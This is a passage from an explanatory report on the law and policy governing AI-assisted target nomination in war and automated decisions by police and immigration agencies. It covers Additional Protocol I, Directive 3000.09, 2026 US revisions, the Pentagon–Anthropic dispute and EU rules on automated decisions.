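Shereshevsky gives another reason to limit volume, arguing that even correct nominations can greatly increase destruction because armies have often refrained from attacking lawful targets only for lack of capacity. In his example, analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 in a day. A perfect reviewer would remove all 100 false names from the list of 1,000 but still approve strikes on the other 900, which could also harm the people living with them.

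## What law and policy require before a flagged person is acted on

Law and policy determine whether an army or police force must give its reviewers time and independent evidence. In war, the main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They apply to every attack, whatever software staff used to choose the target. US policy adds safeguards for autonomous weapons, but these don't cover most software that only recommends targets. Police and immigration authorities work under different laws, and European Union (EU) law covers automated decisions more directly than US law does.

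### The law of war

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times and to attack only military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 applies a similar presumption to houses, schools and places of worship.

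Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

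More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including China, Afghanistan and the United Kingdom. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The treaty itself therefore binds neither the United States nor Israel. It also applies mainly to wars between states, while the United States was fighting armed groups in Afghanistan and Somalia.

Customary law fills much of this gap. Its rules bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The ICRC's study of customary law lists distinction, proportionality and the duty to verify targets among these rules, and finds that all three also apply in conflicts with armed groups. The United States and Israel accept these basic duties but dispute some of the study's details. The presumption of civilian status is less settled. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual long stated that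 this presumption was not customary law, but a July 2023 revision directed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### Whether a score can satisfy these duties

The Protocol does not set a percentage at which doubt begins. The United Kingdom declared on ratifying it that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. Even by that standard, a one-in-ten chance that a man asleep at home is a civilian seems like substantial doubt.

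A high score may also measure something other than whether a person is a lawful target. The ICRC's 2009 guidance takes the view that an army may attack a member of an armed group at any time only if his continuing role is to fight. The United States defines membership more broadly. The Israeli army's check of Lavender reportedly tested for "affiliation" with an organisation that also runs ministries, which is not enough to make a man a lawful target under either standard.

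The duty to verify concerns the effort made to check a target as well as the probability that the target is correct. Suppose two men each have a score of 95. The army has an informant in the first man's street and unheard recordings of his calls, but no further information about the second man. A commander who strikes the first man without consulting these sources has not done everything feasible to verify the target, however accurate the score. Staff can use a score as evidence and to decide whom to check, but it does not replace a check that someone could still make.

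The evidence is also hard to weigh if nobody knows the system's error rate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, argues that the law assumes attackers can foresee how their methods will perform. The briefing says that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can reliably test it, and that test data from one war may not reliably show how a system will perform in the next.

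The presumption of civilian status helps only if someone has doubts about the target. The staff at Minab trusted the database and had no doubts, so the presumption did not protect the school. The duty to verify offers more protection in such cases because it applies even when a commander feels certain. Not every mistake is a violation, however, because the law judges commanders on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time.

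### Whether "feasible" shrinks when the work speeds up

A separate treaty on conventional weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. Those circumstances include the time available. A crew that has found a rocket launcher about to fire can check much less than staff planning next week's strikes, so the law requires less of the crew.

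Armies buy targeting software largely to save time. In 2025 British forces in Estonia tested ASGARD, a prototype that the defence ministry presented as a way to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that if an army chooses a method that leaves less time for verification, it cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This interpretation is not settled law, but it fits the purpose of the rule, because otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by giving the same staff more targets.

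Speed can also make more precautions feasible. If preparing a target takes ten minutes instead of four hours, staff can spend another half hour verifying it and still finish six times as fast as before. Software may also need only a minute to compare a target with current maps, which once took an analyst all morning. Article 57 arguably requires such checks once they are feasible.

### The gap in Directive 3000.09

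The main U.S. policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, though it is often read that way.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A semi-autonomous weapon may help find and rank targets, but it engages only those an operator has selected. It does not need the senior approvals, though it must meet the directive's standards for testing and for data sources that staff can audit.

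The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore covers a drone that suggests targets to its operator, but probably not a headquarters program that suggests the same targets to a planner, who then sends the drone. Both can wrongly suggest the same person as a target. The law of war applies in either case, but the directive doesn't require anyone to show that the headquarters program performs well under realistic conditions before staff use it.

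*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also wants to update the definitions and notes that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

A wider definition would be hard to apply to software that changes often. A weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms or intended targets go beyond what the officials reviewed. Unit 8200 reported updating its systems 150 times in ten days, and three senior officials could hardly review updates that quickly. They could review larger changes, such as a decision to start scoring junior militants or to use a new source of phone data.

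### The 2026 revisions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). According to CSIS, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. A Small Wars Journal summary (2026) describes the update's aim as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. This aim does not necessarily extend the directive to software that only recommends targets.

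The deadline was 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public, so outsiders still have only the 2023 version to examine. Even that version's effects are hard to judge because, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

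The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine, which does cover the planners who use such software. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, approved in April, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from humans starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

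A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The reply and the chapter can both be true, since the chapter describes possible future systems. But someone who monitors a system has to notice an error and step in before it acts, while someone who starts each action can prevent a strike by doing nothing.

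### Proposals at the United Nations and in Congress

UN talks on autonomous weapons have run for years, but software that advises a human decision-maker has received less attention. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain, which led to informal exchanges between governments and other participants in Geneva in June 2026. These exchanges could not impose binding rules.

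In its briefing for the exchanges, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards, such as limits that keep the speed and number of decisions within what users can mentally handle. It also wants armies to disclose how they use AI and to give victims a way to seek redress.

The proposal does not fully define "the basis" for a decision. A broad reading could stop staff from using AI to discover that a supposed naval building is a school. A narrow reading could let an army keep a system like Lavender by pointing to a brief human check. The United States is moving in the opposite direction, since the June memorandum ordered its agencies to adopt AI faster.

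Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those designed to attack people. It accepts that decision-support software may help armies protect civilians, but holds that humans must make the legal judgements themselves. States have not adopted the treaty the ICRC seeks on autonomous weapons, and that treaty would not cover software that only advises.

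Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved AI provisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to test equipment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October 2026 it was unclear whether the final bill would include that provision. A new command could improve testing but might not give reviewers more time.

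On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI targeting. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to give people control over decisions made with AI. The commission can publicise such concerns but cannot send a bill to the House.

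Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one convenes on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says Democrats will then control both chambers and the power to subpoena. Subpoenas could bring results sooner than legislation, which the president can veto. For example, they could produce records of how many nominations reviewers reject.

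### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can also restrict the use of their software by contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions.

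The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge temporarily blocked both actions, according to Hoodline's *Trump fast tracks military AI, vows it will not trample rights* (2026), which cites CBS News. The government then wrote its position into the June memorandum, which requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Agencies can waive this requirement for up to a year.

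An appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by 1 October, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), so the government had the advantage in court, at least for the time being.

The dispute has limited bearing on target nomination, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop a language model from proposing targets for a human to approve, as Anthropic's Claude reportedly did in the war on Iran. The limit on domestic surveillance is more relevant to the screening of immigrants' data, although people could dispute whether a particular search counts as mass surveillance.

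The government has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's executives, and a company that could switch off a system during a battle might endanger soldiers. But allowing "any lawful use" makes the company rely on the government's view of what is lawful. If the relevant rules and error rates are secret, outsiders have little chance to challenge that view.

### Automated decisions by police and immigration authorities

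The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A separate EU directive applies a similar rule to the police. Both allow exceptions where a law authorises the decision and contains safeguards. For the police, those safeguards must include at least the person's right to have a human intervene.

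The word "solely" could leave a large loophole, since an agency might satisfy the rule by having someone click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The case concerned the GDPR, but the police directive has similar wording, so the same reasoning could apply to a police score.

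An earlier ruling, from June 2022, concerned software that checks airline passengers' records for links to terrorism and serious crime. The court required officers to review each match individually before acting against the passenger, and it prohibited self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. It noted that human reviewers had found at least five out of six people flagged by the software in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches.

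That is a false discovery rate of at least 83%, based on the software's results that reviewers rejected. It shows that people can remove a very large number of errors when the law requires them to check each case and they have other records to consult. The rate does not measure how many false matches they missed.

The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or an assessment of their personality, though police may use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts. For high-risk uses, including many in policing and migration, the Act requires human oversight and mentions automation bias. The duties for high-risk uses do not yet apply.

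The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A program that ranks suspects can therefore fall under the Act when police use it, but not when only an army or intelligence service does. Governments argued that military and security work needs its own rules, but the exclusion means that the Act's safeguards do not apply where a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

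The United States has no general rule against solely automated decisions. The Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process, and it also protects non-citizens in the country. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three factors: the individual's interest; the risk of a wrong decision and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

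This test requires evidence that agencies seldom collect. A judge needs something like a false discovery rate to estimate the risk of a wrong decision, and needs to know how many errors an extra safeguard would catch to estimate its value. The test can be demanding when someone could lose their liberty, but courts usually apply it after an agency has acted, and only if the person can get a case to court. That is especially hard for foreigners whose visas have been revoked, because courts rarely review visa decisions.

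Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, one of the students whose records ICE terminated, had to sue, and she won on an administrative law ground that doesn't depend on whether a human or a computer made the decision. Under the European approach, an agency should have a human check the decision before it acts, although a wrongly flagged person may still need a court to enforce that duty.

Hendrix and Jackson report that in November 2026, Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to 12 companies that supply DHS, including Palantir, to ask about their contracts and how they handle data.

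### Numbers and judgement

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, whose work Human Rights Watch cites, objects that officers can rely on numbers instead of making the judgement the law requires. Proportionality involves comparing things with no common unit, such as the death of a child and the loss of an enemy commander. If a screen shows an estimate of 12 civilian deaths and a limit of 15, an officer may treat the strike as acceptable without asking what killing the target would achieve. He may also stop looking for ways to reduce the expected deaths, such as waiting until the family has left.

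This is a strong objection to numerical limits on civilian deaths, but it is weaker when applied to a person's identity, because whether a man belongs to a group is a question of fact, even if the answer is uncertain. An analyst who says he is "confident" is also making an estimate, but one too vague to check against the results. US officers had no score for the man they killed in Takhar, yet they were certain about him. A number can improve judgement if staff know how often it has been right and can still look at the evidence behind it.

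Better data may also help an army foresee harm. *Deciding under algorithms*, an article by the independent researcher Geairon on the ICRC's blog, gives the example of an electricity substation that serves both soldiers and civilians. Commanders used to have only a general idea of what would happen if they destroyed it. Software can model the network and estimate how long the power would be off, which districts would lose water and how hospitals would cope. A commander could then choose another target, or a method that causes a shorter blackout.

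Geairon argues that software that can predict harm raises the standard of care, since a commander who has it cannot easily call that harm unforeseeable. But its predictions can be wrong if the data leave out, for example, an improvised repair that keeps a clinic supplied or an unofficial road that aid workers use, and the precision of the output can make such gaps hard to notice.

The argument is more convincing for predicting blackouts than for predicting who secretly belongs to an armed group. After a strike on an electricity network, engineers can compare the predicted blackout with the real one and correct the model, but an army that kills a suspect may never learn whether he was a member. Even good predictions spare civilians only if commanders act on them, and an army can use the time the predictions save to strike more targets.

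### The cost of mandatory review

Critics of mandatory review object that delay can also kill people, because a militant whom an officer does not strike today may fire a rocket tonight. This objection is sound in some cases, depending on how soon the target is likely to attack.

Suppose review delays 100 strikes by a day, ten of the nominations are false, and reviewers catch five of them. Counting only the people on the list, review saves five civilians. The delay cancels out this benefit if the 90 real militants kill five people in that day, or one person for every 18 militants. That rate is plausible for crews preparing to fire rockets, but much less so for low-ranking men asleep at home. The benefit of review is larger if the five strikes would also have killed the families of the misidentified men.

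A rule can take account of this difference. Directive 3000.09 already exempts some human-supervised weapons from senior approval if they defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks and target only things such as incoming missiles, not people. A rule on nominations could similarly allow a shorter check when an attack is imminent and require a full check in all other cases. The officer would have to record why they chose the shorter check, and someone outside the operation would have to audit those records, because commanders might come to call every target urgent.

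### Review that only shifts blame

Mandatory review can also make matters worse if it is mainly a formality. An officer who has 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence cannot prevent many errors, but he is still recorded as having approved the strike. If it goes wrong, his superiors and the families of the dead can blame him, and the software company can point out that a human made the decision.

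According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting its obligations at every level. Holding people accountable is better than blaming the machine, but it is fair only if they had the time and authority to refuse. A requirement for "human approval" is therefore too vague unless it specifies what evidence the reviewer must see and how many cases one person may decide in a day, and protects reviewers who reject a nomination.

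Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include the commander who lowered the threshold or demanded more targets, as well as the last person to approve the strike. Convicting any of them of a war crime is difficult because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and each person may honestly have relied on someone else's work.

The state remains responsible for what its forces do, even if no individual is guilty, and may owe compensation for an unlawful strike. But families have few courts in which to claim it. They would also need to know that the army had used an algorithm's score, and armies seldom disclose this.
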